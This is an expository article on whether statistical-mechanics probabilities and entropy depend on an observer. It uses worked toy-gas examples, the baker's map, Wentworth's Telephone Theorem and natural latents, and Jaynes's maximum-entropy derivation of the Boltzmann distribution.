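# Maximum-entropy probability and whether natural abstractions depend on an observer

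## Background: microstates, entropy, and what it means to depend on an observer

Statistical mechanics uses the motion of molecules and assumptions about probability to explain how matter behaves in bulk, for example why a gas presses on its container or why heat spreads. Physicists largely agree on how to calculate with these probabilities but disagree about what the probabilities describe. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that they describe what an observer does not know about the molecules, and called the theory's best-known quantity, entropy, anthropomorphic.

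A claim from AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, seems to conflict with this. John Wentworth, who wants to know which concepts any intelligent system would end up with, argues in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) that a gas has a natural summary, consisting of its energy, number of molecules and volume. He says that after a short time these numbers hold everything that anyone can use to predict the gas. He calls this a property of the physical gas, the same for a human, an alien or a superintelligence. But his argument starts from an observer who is uncertain about the molecules, and its mathematical versions use probabilities throughout.

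### A gas in a box

The microstate of a gas is its complete physical state. Describing the microstate of a gas of n molecules takes 6n numbers, three for the position and three for the momentum of each molecule (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics*, 2023). A litre of air contains roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so its microstate is a list of about 10²³ numbers. Physicists picture this list as one point in a space of 6n dimensions, called phase space, and the history of the gas as a line through that space. In classical mechanics, the present point determines the whole line, past and future.

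In practice, people describe a gas by a few large-scale variables rather than by such a list. A macrostate is the set of all microstates that share the same values of those variables. Every microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate, which contains a great many others. Swapping two identical molecules, for example, changes the microstate but not the macrostate. Grouping microstates and ignoring the differences within each group is called coarse-graining. In *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) do this by choosing some variables, rounding each one to the precision of a large-scale measurement, and grouping microstates whose rounded values all agree. This method doesn't specify which variables to choose or how coarsely to round them, so different physicists may choose differently.

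For example, suppose a toy gas has four numbered molecules in a box, and we record only whether each is in the left half or the right half. Mathematically, this is the same as four coins showing heads or tails. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 microstates. If the only large-scale variable is the number of molecules on the left, there are five macrostates, containing 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 microstates.

### Two entropies

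The Boltzmann entropy of a system is k log W, where k is a constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and W is the number of microstates in the system's current macrostate (or, for a real gas, the macrostate's volume in phase space). Dropping k and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the entropy in bits, which is often convenient. If molecules 1 and 2 are on the left and the other two are on the right, the macrostate is "two on the left", W is 6, and the entropy is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. If all four are on the left, W is 1 and the entropy is zero.

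With four molecules, the even split accounts for only 6 of the 16 microstates. With a million molecules, fewer than one microstate in 10⁸⁰ has a left-hand share outside the range from 49 to 51 per cent. More generally, Goldstein and colleagues say that among all microstates with a given energy, a single macrostate, thermal equilibrium, usually takes up more than 99.99 per cent of the volume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions exceptions in which the non-equilibrium macrostates together take up more volume than the equilibrium one.

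The Gibbs entropy also requires a probability distribution, which assigns each microstate a probability p so that the probabilities add up to one. The entropy is −k Σ p log p, summed over the microstates. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used the same formula without the physical constant. For a system with four states of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, Shannon's formula gives 1.75 bits. This is also the average number of yes/no questions needed to find the actual state, asking about the most likely state first. If all 16 microstates of the toy gas are equally probable, the entropy is 4 bits. If only the six microstates of the even split are possible, and equally probable, it is 2.58 bits, the same as the Boltzmann entropy of that macrostate.

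The two entropies agree here because the distribution is flat over exactly one macrostate. Suppose instead that a hidden machine tosses a coin. On heads it pushes all four molecules to the left, and on tails it places two on each side at random. The distribution now gives probability 1/2 to one microstate and 1/12 to each of six others, so its Gibbs entropy is 2.29 bits. The Boltzmann entropy of the gas in the box is either 0 or 2.58 bits, depending on how the coin fell. For a large system in equilibrium the two entropies agree to a very good approximation, but away from equilibrium they can differ. Goldstein and colleagues trace the difference to the fact that Boltzmann entropy is a function of the microstate, while Gibbs entropy is a function of a probability distribution. A gas has a microstate whether or not anyone knows it, but it does not have a probability distribution in the same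 plain sense, and someone has to say where the distribution comes from.

Jaynes took the opposite view, that the Gibbs entropy is fundamental, though part of the disagreement is about names. In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, Jaynes (1965) rejected a Boltzmann formula that uses only the probabilities for a single molecule and so leaves out the forces between molecules. He accepted a different Boltzmann formula, k log W, and derived it from the Gibbs entropy.

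When microstates are grouped into macrostates, the Gibbs entropy equals the uncertainty about which macrostate the system is in plus the average uncertainty that remains within the macrostate. Shannon took this rule as an axiom. For the toy gas with 16 equally probable microstates, the two parts are 2.03 and 1.97 bits, which add up to 4. Attard (2024), in *Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy*, warns against applying this rule directly to physics. He defines thermodynamic entropy as the logarithm of a total weight. The weights contain physical information that the probabilities lack, since doubling every weight leaves the probabilities unchanged. In general, thermodynamic entropy then differs from the Gibbs entropy by the average entropy of a microstate. That difference is zero for an isolated gas whose microstates all have weight one, so the warning matters more for systems that exchange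 energy or particles with their surroundings.

The formula also doesn't specify what the numbers p represent. *Variability as a better characterization of Shannon entropy* (Carcassi, Aidala and Barbour, 2021) applies it to a country's pets, of which 48 per cent are cats, 27 per cent are dogs and the rest belong to four rarer kinds. The entropy is 1.98 bits, but it doesn't measure anyone's uncertainty, because the percentages are shares of a population. The paper also compares two lotteries. One pays either a million dollars or nothing, with equal probability, and the other pays either a million or half a million, also with equal probability. Both have an entropy of one bit, although a player in the second lottery knows more, since they are certain to win at least half a million. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and it can measure ignorance only if the distribution already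 describes ignorance.

### Mutual information

Mutual information is the number of bits you learn about one variable by learning another, under a given probability distribution. It equals the sum of the two variables' separate entropies minus the entropy of the pair. In the toy gas, the two variables could be the side molecule 1 is on and the side molecule 2 is on.

| Possible arrangements, all equally probable | Gibbs entropy | Mutual information between the sides of molecules 1 and 2 |
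|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| The 6 with two molecules on each side | 2.58 bits | 0.08 bits |
| The 2 with all four molecules on one side | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The arrangement with all four molecules on the left is possible under both the top row and the bottom row. Under the top row, knowing which side molecule 1 is on gives no information about molecule 2, while under the bottom row it determines which side molecule 2 is on. Mutual information is therefore a property of a distribution and can't be determined from a single arrangement.

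The physicist Carlo Rovelli has tried to define information in purely physical terms. His *Relative information at the foundation of physics* (2013) defines one system as having information about another when a physical constraint leaves the pair fewer joint states than they would have if they varied freely. His *Meaning = Information + Evolution* (2016) gives the example of a compass needle, where the polarity of one end fixes that of the other whether or not a mind is present. For strict constraints like this, counting the allowed combinations is enough to measure the information. But most correlations in a gas are matters of degree. To measure those, Rovelli also uses probability distributions, which again raises the question of what the probabilities describe.

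### The question

Wentworth's more recent work describes a natural summary as a natural latent, a variable that meets two conditions on a probability distribution. First, the parts of the system are independent given the variable, meaning that they have zero mutual information once it is known. Second, the variable can be recovered from any one part, meaning that knowing that part leaves little uncertainty about the variable.

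If Jaynes was right that the distribution describes someone's ignorance, then the theory seems to identify a summary of that ignorance. Someone ignorant of different things would have a different distribution and, as the table shows, different mutual information between the same molecules, and so perhaps a different summary. Is a natural summary defined by these probabilities still a property of the gas, or does it depend on the observer?

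Energy and the position of the seventeenth molecule are both functions of the microstate, so being a function of the microstate can't explain why the summary includes energy but not that position. The explanation depends on probabilities. The summary need not be subjective just because the probabilities are, since many different distributions could yield the same summary. If every distribution that a real observer could have yields the same summary, the choice among them doesn't affect it.

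### What a physical probability might be

Philosophers and physicists have offered at least four accounts of the probabilities in statistical mechanics.

- A state of information: the probability is how strongly someone with given information should expect a microstate, which is the ignorance reading.
- A frequency: the probability is the proportion of cases, in a long series of gases prepared in the same way, in which the microstate falls in a given region.
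- A measure of how typical a microstate is: the probability is the share of possible microstates that have some property, so that a property of the vast majority is what one should expect.
- An objective chance: the probability is a feature of the world, there whether or not anyone has beliefs about it.

All four accounts are compatible with the same calculations. The philosopher David Albert, for instance, postulates that the probability of finding the microstate in some part of a macrostate equals that part's share of the macrostate's volume. A defender of any of the four could adopt this rule and explain it in their own way.

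The accounts also overlap in practice. Jaynes said that the volume of phase space compatible with a few measurements shows how ignorant the observer is of the microstate. He added that it also shows how much control an experimenter has, because each repetition of the experiment starts from a different microstate somewhere in that volume. This second reading is close to a frequency. Objective chance faces a difficulty in classical physics, where the present microstate already fixes the future. The philosopher Barry Loewer proposed using David Lewis's theory of chance to allow for it. In *Chance in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, Frigg (2008) raised two objections to the proposal and concluded that it could meet them only by reading the probabilities as statements about knowledge.

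### Relative and subjective

An observer here is any physical system, not necessarily a mind, that records something about another system. Rovelli remarks in his 1996 paper *Relational Quantum Mechanics* that even a table lamp can be an observer in this sense, because a hand has a velocity relative to the lamp.

A quantity can be relative to an observer without being subjective, as speed shows. A train travels at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the platform, at 20 relative to a car driving in the same direction at 80, and at zero relative to a seated passenger. The question "How fast is the train going?" has no answer until someone says relative to what, but then the answer is a matter of fact. The passenger can work out the train's speed relative to the platform as well as to herself, and none of the three speeds changes if she falls asleep or believes the train has stopped. Some facts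 are also the same for every observer, such as the fact that the train gains 20 kilometres on the car every hour.

So "it depends on the observer" may mean several things, and the toy gas can illustrate most of them.

A quantity may depend on what someone happens to believe, which is subjectivity in the ordinary sense. Suppose a person has a groundless hunch that molecule 1 is on the left, and gives this a probability of 0.9 while giving each of the other molecules a probability of 0.5. The Gibbs entropy of that person's distribution is 3.47 bits instead of 4. When the hunch passes, the entropy will return to 4 bits, though nothing has happened in the box.

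A quantity may depend only on the information an observer has, so that observers with the same information agree on it. Someone who knows only that two molecules are on the left is left with six possible microstates and an entropy of 2.58 bits, while someone who also knows that molecule 1 is one of the two is left with three microstates and an entropy of 1.58 bits. Both are correct, and anyone else with the same information as either of them should get the same entropy, if there is a rule for turning information into probabilities. Ignorance in Jaynes's sense is of this kind, and much of his work was an attempt to supply that rule.

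A quantity may depend on which variables an observer can measure and control. Rovelli's example is a box of balls that differ in colour and electric charge. In a version with four balls, balls 1 and 2 are white and the others black, while balls 1 and 3 are charged and the others neutral. Balls 1 and 2 are on the left. An observer who can see colour but not charge finds both white balls and no black ones on the left. Only one arrangement fits, so the entropy is zero. A colour-blind observer who can detect charge finds one charged and one neutral ball on the left. Four arrangements fit, so the entropy is 2 bits. Rovelli concludes that both observers are right, because entropy is a property of the relation between two interacting systems.

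This differs from dependence on information, because an observer may know about a variable but be unable to act on it. Rovelli (2015), in *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, considers a box of air. If the air interacts with its surroundings only through an ordinary piston, one entropy function describes it. If it interacts through two pistons, one with a filter that lets oxygen through and the other with a filter for nitrogen, a different function describes it. Getting from the first situation to the second requires fitting the filters, not just knowing the proportions of the two gases. Goldstein and colleagues, who reject the ignorance reading, accept that the choice of large-scale variables brings a human element into the Boltzmann entropy too, but they think this element matters less as the number of molecules grows.

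Rovelli compares such quantities to the rotation of the sky, which is real but comes from the Earth spinning beneath the observer. He also conjectures that the difference between past and future is perspectival in the same way, an idea that his later paper *The layers that build up the notion of time* (2021) calls speculative. His more modest claim, that a macroscopic description of a system is relative to a second system that interacts with it through only a few variables, does not require the conjecture.

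Finally, a quantity may depend on the observer having some limit, whatever the limit is. A newspaper photograph consists of black dots on white paper, but from far enough away, everyone with finitely sharp eyesight sees the same smooth grey. People with sharper eyesight have to stand further back, but they then see the same shade. Only someone with infinitely sharp eyesight would see dots at every distance. The grey therefore depends on eyesight having a limit, and hardly at all on what the limit is. Wentworth's argument about the gas has the same form. The only thing it requires of the observer's knowledge or beliefs is "any uncertainty" about the initial microstate, and he thinks even a superintelligence would have some for a real gas.

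## The argument that a gas's summary belongs to the gas

Wentworth considers a gas left alone in a closed box. Each molecule affects only what is near it, so information about one part of the gas can reach distant places or later times only through whatever lies between. Collisions magnify any small uncertainty until an observer has lost almost everything they knew about the gas. The exceptions are quantities that the motion never changes, which for this gas are energy, number of molecules and volume, the three in Wentworth's summary. Once the rest is lost, he says in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, any observer can do no better than to assume the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, the standard spread of molecular speeds for those three numbers.

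Wentworth calls this a "territory-first" argument because it describes the gas and mentions minds only in passing. Years earlier, he had made the same point to a reader who worried that human mathematics might build human concepts into the result. He replied that information at a distance is "more a property of the universe than of the observer", like the conservation of energy or the second law of thermodynamics, under which entropy tends to increase. Wentworth thought it made little practical difference that somebody has to write the equations down. Aliens with radically different theories of physics would still have to respect the conservation of energy or make wrong predictions. Energy is a better example for his argument than entropy, because Jaynes called entropy anthropomorphic.

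### Local interactions

Nothing travels faster than light, so an object can directly affect only things next to it in space and time. A thermometer across the room from a radiator responds to the air touching it, which responded to the air next to that, and so on back to the radiator. In episode 15 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth pictures these layers of air as nested shells around the source. Each shell is a Markov blanket, the statistical term for a boundary through which everything inside must act on everything outside. Someone who knows the full state of the blanket can learn nothing more about the outside by examining the inside.

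The layers can also be moments in time. In the closed box, the complete microstate at 12:01 separates the gas at noon from the gas at 12:02, because the gas at noon can affect the later gas only through that microstate.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked about a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that different information about the house would travel in each direction, and that most directions would get neither signal. So the summary depends on where the observer stands, much as a train's speed depends on how the observer is moving, but it doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

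### What collisions do to small uncertainties

Wentworth usually pictures a gas as balls on a billiard table that never slow down. He says in the interview that each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty in a ball's direction, while Heninger (2023) gives a factor of about five for a pinball bouncing between disks. In *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, Wentworth explains this growth using the digits of each ball's position. A measurement gives the leading digits but almost no information about much later ones. As the balls collide, their large-scale arrangement comes to depend on later and later digits, until it depends on ones that nobody measured.

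The baker's map, a standard example from the mathematics of chaos, makes this exact. The state is a point in a square, with its horizontal position x and vertical position y written in binary. Each step moves the first digit of x to the front of y, so the other digits of x move up one place and the old digits of y move back one place. For example, x = 0.1011… and y = 0.0100… become x = 0.011… and y = 0.10100…. Geometrically, the step stretches the square to twice its width, flattens it to half its height, cuts it down the middle and stacks the right half on the left, as a baker might do with dough.

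Suppose each point also has one of eight colours. A point's colour never changes, and it stands in for the energy of a gas. An instrument reads the colour and the first ten digits of both x and y. An observer takes one reading and then tries to predict later ones.

| Steps after the reading | Where the 20 measured digits are now | Digits of the next reading that the observer can predict | Can the observer predict the colour? |
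|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | places 1–10 of x and 1–10 of y | 20 | yes |
| 5 | places 1–5 of x and 1–15 of y | 15 | yes |
| 10 | places 1–20 of y | 10 | yes |
| 15 | places 6–25 of y | 5 | yes |
| 20 | places 11–30 of y | 0 | yes |

After twenty steps, the colour is the only part of the instrument's reading that the observer can predict. The observer still knows all twenty digits, but they have moved too far down y for the instrument to read. In a real gas the digits also mix, and Wentworth says that the observer ends up with a lot of information about the leading and lower digits combined, but very little about either alone. He compares this to hearing that two hidden coins landed the same way up, which tells you that they match but not how either one landed.

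Wentworth also gives a more general reason to expect this. Suppose a function with a million binary inputs and one binary output is chosen at random from all such functions. If you know every input except one, you have on average half a bit of information about the output. With ten inputs unknown you have about 0.0007 bits, and with fifty unknown, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Almost every function with many inputs becomes this unpredictable when a few inputs are missing. The number of 1s among the million inputs is an exception, because fifty unknown inputs leave it uncertain by at most 50 in about 500,000. The total energy of a gas is a similar sum. The comparison makes Wentworth's claim plausible but does not prove it, because a gas follows particular laws, not a randomly chosen function. He says only that chaos "very roughly" gives the gas the same property.

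### The Telephone Theorem

The theorem takes its name from the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Leon Lang, in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, states it for a chain of variables M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, each of which depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. M₀ is the original message, and the others are successive Markov blankets. Writing I(M₀; Mₙ) for the mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ, we have

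I(M₀; M₁) ≥ I(M₀; M₂) ≥ I(M₀; M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

M₂ depends on M₀ only through M₁, so I(M₀; M₁) equals I(M₀; M₂) plus whatever information M₁ adds about M₀ once M₂ is known. That extra amount can't be negative, so the information about M₀ can't rise from one layer to the next. Since it also can't fall below zero, it must approach a limit, and the drop between successive layers must shrink towards zero.

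Lang then works out what it takes for the drop to be exactly zero. Someone who knows Mₙ₊₁ must learn nothing more about M₀ from Mₙ, which means that both layers must give the same probabilities for M₀. So I(M₀; Mₙ) = I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) if and only if

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, where fₙ(m) = P(M₀ | Mₙ = m).

The function fₙ turns a layer into the probabilities that a person who saw only that layer should give to each possible original message. Information survives only if some function of each layer agrees with some function of the next.

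Suppose the message is two random bits. Each player passes on the first bit perfectly and mishears the second one time in ten. Information about the original message falls from 2 bits to 1.53 after one whisper, 1.08 after five and 1.008 after ten. It approaches 1 bit, the information in the first bit.

According to *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to a long critique of the theory, the theorem does not limit the size of the summary. Readers have often taken the theorem to prove more than it does. Wentworth had sometimes cited it as a reason to expect a low-dimensional summary, but he later agreed that he had overstated this because he had relied on intuitions from physics.

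The layers also need not agree exactly at any finite stage. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, then two to match each of those, and so on, throwing away the old pieces and making a small random error in every cut. No two generations agree exactly, but the average length changes less and less from one generation to the next because the errors increasingly cancel out. The final average is within about one cut's error of the original length.

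*A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* objects that the theorem is informative only for infinitely long chains. Lang's version applies to neighbouring layers of a finite chain, but only if they hold exactly the same amount of information. The objection matters for the gas because Wentworth's conclusion is about what happens "after a short time". The theorem doesn't give an estimate of how long this takes, so that part of the argument depends only on chaos.

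### Natural latents

The Telephone Theorem is about information passed along a chain. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead compare two parts of a system directly. They call the parts X₁ and X₂ and the candidate summary Λ. Λ is a latent variable, which is a variable in an observer's model of the system that the observer infers from other things. To be a natural latent, Λ must meet the two conditions given earlier, which they call mediation and redundancy.

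- Mediation, or independence of the parts given Λ: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy, or recovery of Λ from either part: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In the approximate version, a small amount of uncertainty about Λ may remain.

Their main example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, with two well-separated chunks of the gas as the parts. Given the temperature, the detailed states of the chunks are independent, and the temperature can be estimated from either chunk alone. Larger chunks give a more precise estimate. If the molecules' speeds follow the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, an estimate of temperature from the motion of N molecules has a typical relative error of √(2/(3N)), which is about 40 per cent for four molecules and about five parts in a billion for a cubic millimetre of air.

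A quantity can stay constant forever and still fail both conditions. A comment on *Maybe Insensitive Functions* describes a long row of coins in which every step turns over an even number of them, chosen at random. Whether the number of heads is odd or even never changes. But if just one coin is hidden, the others give no clue to whether the number is odd or even, so redundancy fails. Mediation also fails, because anyone who knows whether the number is odd or even can work out any one coin from all the others.

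Wentworth and Lorell ask when two observers with different concepts can translate between those concepts. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same X₁ and X₂ and use a latent variable that satisfies mediation. They prove that Alice is guaranteed to be able to compute her latent from Bob's, whichever latent he has chosen, if and only if hers is natural.

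The "if" half holds because Bob's latent must contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share. This includes Alice's latent, since each part alone determines it. For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since either one satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to be computable from Bob's in both cases, it has to be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. Therefore, if Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each can compute the other's, and the two contain the same information.

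The results also hold approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch nearly always reveals the median of the first, except when the coin is almost fair, and on average only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty remain. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias nearly determines the median.

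Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the parts are independent once you know that shared value. Wentworth and Lorell tried to prove that any system with a looser kind of latent, which need not be a function of the parts, also has one of the stricter kind. An update to the online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in the proof, and the question remains open.

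For the dispute about observers, the most important line of the paper comes before any of the theorems. It is the assumption that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model).

Suppose all four molecules of the toy gas are on the left, and let X₁ and X₂ be the sides that molecules 1 and 2 are on. If Bob knows only that all four are on the same side, that side is an exact natural latent for him, because each molecule reveals it. If Alice thinks all sixteen arrangements are equally probable, X₁ and X₂ share no information under her distribution, and her only natural latent is a constant. If the molecules were instead split two and two, someone who knew only that would have a distribution with no exact natural latent. So the theorem shows that observers can translate their summaries if their predictions agree, but it doesn't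 show that their predictions will agree.

In Wentworth's account of the gas, chaos leads two observers to agree. They may start with different details about the molecules, but those details soon become useless for prediction, and both observers can then predict only from the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. If that is right, the 2025 theorem applies to them from then on.

### Where the observer enters

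Let M₀ in the Telephone Theorem be the microstate of the closed gas at noon, and let M₁, M₂ and so on be its microstates at later times. Because each microstate has only one future and one past, two different microstates never turn into the same one. By Liouville's theorem in classical mechanics, a region of phase space also keeps its volume as its points move, however much the motion stretches and folds it. The baker's map similarly preserves area. The points compatible with the observer's first reading begin as one small square with sides of 1/1,024. After twenty steps they form 1,024 thin strips that run the full width of the large square and have the same total area as the small one.

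A gas like this loses no information about its starting microstate. If the microstate at noon has 4 bits of entropy, every later microstate carries all 4 bits of information about it, and the function fₙ gives probability 1 to a single starting microstate. Under the Telephone Theorem, the conserved information is therefore the whole microstate, all 10²³ numbers. The theorem still holds for the gas, since it allows for chains that lose nothing, but on its own it gives no short summary.

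In the interview, Filan pressed Wentworth on this, asking where any uncertainty comes from if different initial states always lead to different later states, as Filan thinks they do even in quantum mechanics. Wentworth's answer brought an observer into the argument. He said that the function that merges different states maps the system's state to your observations, not to its future state. A ruler has marks only so close together, so many arrangements of the balls look the same to a person using it.

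The baker's map shows the effect of that step. Suppose all the colours, and both values of every unmeasured digit, are equally probable. The full state at any time determines the first reading completely. But if we replace the full state with what the instrument shows, the information a later reading gives about the first falls from 23 bits to 18 after five steps, 13 after ten, 8 after fifteen and 3 after twenty. It then stays at 3 bits, which is the information about the colour. Replacing the full state with the reading has therefore produced a short summary without changing how the points move.

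Applying the Telephone Theorem to readings instead of full states also requires assuming that each reading depends on earlier ones only through the one just before it. This is true of the baker's map with these probabilities, but it may not be true of readings of a real gas, because an old reading can contain relevant information that the latest one lacks.

Taken literally, Wentworth's requirement of "any uncertainty" about the initial microstate is too weak. An observer might know that the gas is in one of two exact microstates but not know which. Each microstate has only one future, so the observer will always have one bit of uncertainty and will predict the gas far better than the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution does. The argument requires uncertainty over a whole region of phase space, including all the digits beyond some point. A measurement of limited precision leaves this kind of uncertainty,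 and Wentworth states the assumption that way in *Maybe Insensitive Functions*.

No real box is perfectly closed, and outside disturbances to its walls make the gas's next microstate uncertain even for someone who knows the present one. The gas by itself therefore loses information about its past. But that information passes into the walls and the surroundings, and a complete description of the gas and its surroundings together would still contain it. The information counts as lost only if an observer leaves the surroundings out of the description and assigns probabilities to what they might do.

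Filan also asked what it could mean, in a deterministic world, to say that he has little mutual information with the billiard balls. Wentworth proposed having Filan guess where the balls are, having someone else measure their positions to the nearest nanometre, and calculating how much Filan knew from how well his guesses matched the measurements. The amount of information is then a fact that other people can check, but it is a fact about Filan and the balls together, and it depends on Filan's guesses being coherent enough to imply probabilities.

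### Conserving energy and losing everything else

Wentworth's conclusion combines two claims that need different support. The first is that the energy of the isolated gas stays constant. If E(M) is the energy of microstate M, then E(Mₙ) = E(M₀) for every possible history. This is true of a single gas with a single history, and it involves no probabilities or observer.

The other claim is that nothing else is useful for prediction. If R₀ is a reading of the gas now and Rₙ is a reading some time later, this means that

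I(R₀; Rₙ | energy, number of molecules, volume) ≈ 0.

Someone who knows the three numbers gains almost nothing from the rest of the first reading. But someone must supply a probability distribution before mutual information has a value, and must specify what the instrument can read before R has a meaning. So whether the rest of the reading is useless depends on an observer in a way that the constancy of energy does not.

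If the function may change with time, as it may in the Telephone Theorem, conservation alone can't pick out the right summary, because a closed gas then has a vast number of conserved quantities. One is the position of molecule 17 at noon. The present microstate determines it, since we could in principle run the motion backwards, and its value never changes. In the baker's map, the first digit of x at the start is the tenth digit of y after ten steps and the twentieth after twenty. The digit is never lost, but an instrument that reads only ten digits can't read it from the eleventh step on.

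A tiny change in the microstate changes the energy only slightly, but it may completely change the noon position of molecule 17. This difference comes from the physics of the gas and, like the conservation of energy, doesn't depend on probabilities. It gives Wentworth a good reason to say that the gas itself makes energy a better summary. The physics also determines what else the summary should include. In a perfectly smooth spherical container, for example, collisions with the wall don't change the gas's angular momentum about the centre, so an observer should keep track of that too.

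Insensitivity explains why energy remains useful but not why everything else stops being useful. That requires the unmeasured digits to be unrelated to the measured ones. If the digits of a point in the baker's map, running back through y and forward through x, repeat every twenty places, an observer who knows this can predict every later reading from the first. The colour is then no longer the only thing worth remembering.

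But ruling out such cases doesn't require one particular distribution. Suppose one observer thinks that each unmeasured digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and another thinks that each has a 90 per cent chance of being 1, independently of the rest. They will disagree about what the instrument will show after twenty steps, but both will find that only the colour from the first reading still helps to predict it.

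## Jaynes's rule for assigning probabilities from incomplete information

Jaynes thought the two observers of the baker's map should not disagree about the unmeasured digits. He wanted probabilities in science to follow from information alone, and without evidence that favours 1 over 0, a 90 per cent chance of 1 is only an opinion. In 1957 he proposed the rule of maximum entropy, or maxent, which is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that fit the available information.

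Holmes recounts in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that Jaynes found Shannon's theory in the Princeton library as a graduate student and ranked it as the most important scientific work since the Dirac equation. Shannon had derived his formula for uncertainty without mentioning heat or molecules. This suggested to Jaynes that the standard calculations of statistical mechanics were a special case of reasoning from incomplete information. On this view, physics supplies the possible states of a system and their energies, and the rest is inference. He therefore saw no need to assume that a gas is ergodic, meaning that over long times it spends time in each accessible region of phase space in proportion to the region's volume. He held that even if an experiment contradicted the results, they would still have been the best estimates anyone could make from that information.

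### Deriving the distribution

Suppose a system has n possible states, and we know only that some quantity f has the average value F. The probabilities must satisfy Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢfᵢ = F, which usually leaves infinitely many candidates. To find the one with the greatest entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, we use Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for maximising something under constraints. We subtract α(Σ pᵢ − 1) and λ(Σ pᵢfᵢ − F) from H, where α and λ are constants still to be found, and set the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero:

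−ln pᵢ − 1 − α − λfᵢ = 0.

So ln pᵢ is a constant minus λfᵢ, which gives

pᵢ = e^(−λfᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(−λfᵢ).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and we choose λ so that the average equals F. If we know several averages, the exponent has one term for each: −λ₁f₁ − λ₂f₂ − ….

To check that this is a maximum, let q be any other distribution that meets the constraints. Because ln pᵢ is linear in fᵢ, its average is the same under q as under p, so H(p) − H(q) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ). This sum is never negative and is zero only when q and p are identical.

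Jaynes liked to illustrate the rule with a die. A fair die averages 3.5 spots, but suppose we know only that this one averages 4.5 in the long run. Here fᵢ is the number of spots on face i, and λ is −0.371, which makes each face 1.449 times as probable as the face with one spot fewer.

| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 2.58 bits |
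| Average 4.5, maxent | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 2.33 bits |
| Average 4.5, no 1s or 2s | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 2 bits |

The bottom row has the right average too, but it rules out two faces, and nothing we learned justifies that.

Jaynes (1968) also gave a counting argument in *Prior Probabilities*. Among sequences of 1,000 die rolls that average exactly 4.5, more than 10⁹⁰ times as many have 54 ones, 79 twos, 114 threes, 166 fours, 240 fives and 347 sixes as have 250 each of threes, fours, fives and sixes. In general, the maxent distribution matches the frequencies that can occur in the most ways. If all sequences with the right average are equally likely, the observed frequencies will almost certainly be close to this distribution.

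### From the die to the gas

For a gas, microstates take the place of faces and energy takes the place of spots. If we know only the average energy, the same derivation gives

pᵢ = e^(−βEᵢ) / Z,

which is the Boltzmann distribution, with β in place of λ. When two bodies can exchange energy and we know only their combined average, there is one constraint and so one β for both. A quantity that is equal in bodies in thermal contact is a measure of temperature, and comparison with an ideal gas shows that β = 1/kT. The energy of a dilute gas is a sum of separate terms, one for each molecule, so the exponential splits into a product of factors e^(−mv²/2kT). That is the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, which Wentworth says any observer of the gas will end up using.

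An isolated gas has a definite energy, but the constraint fixes only the average. The difference hardly matters for a large system. Under the Boltzmann distribution, the energy of a litre of air from its molecules' motion through space varies by about five parts in a trillion. Jaynes attributed the success of statistical mechanics to distributions this sharp. When the distribution is broader, maxent predicts little. In his example, X-ray experiments had shown that impurity atoms in a crystal mildly prefer certain sites, with an average of 0.3 for cos(kx), where x is the atom's position. Maxent then gives an estimate of 0.48 for sin²(kx), with a standard deviation of 0.35, which is almost uninformative because the quantity has to lie between 0 and 1 anyway.

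### The same information, the same probabilities

Jaynes accepted that these probabilities are subjective in one sense, because they describe a state of knowledge and no experiment on the system measures them. He called them objective because two people with the same relevant information must assign the same probabilities, whatever their personalities. The statistician Leonard Savage and others had allowed people with the same evidence to assign different probabilities, as long as each person was consistent. Jaynes thought this kind of probability belonged to psychology. Baierlein (2004), reviewing Jaynes's textbook *Probability Theory*, places him in an "objective degree-of-belief" school.

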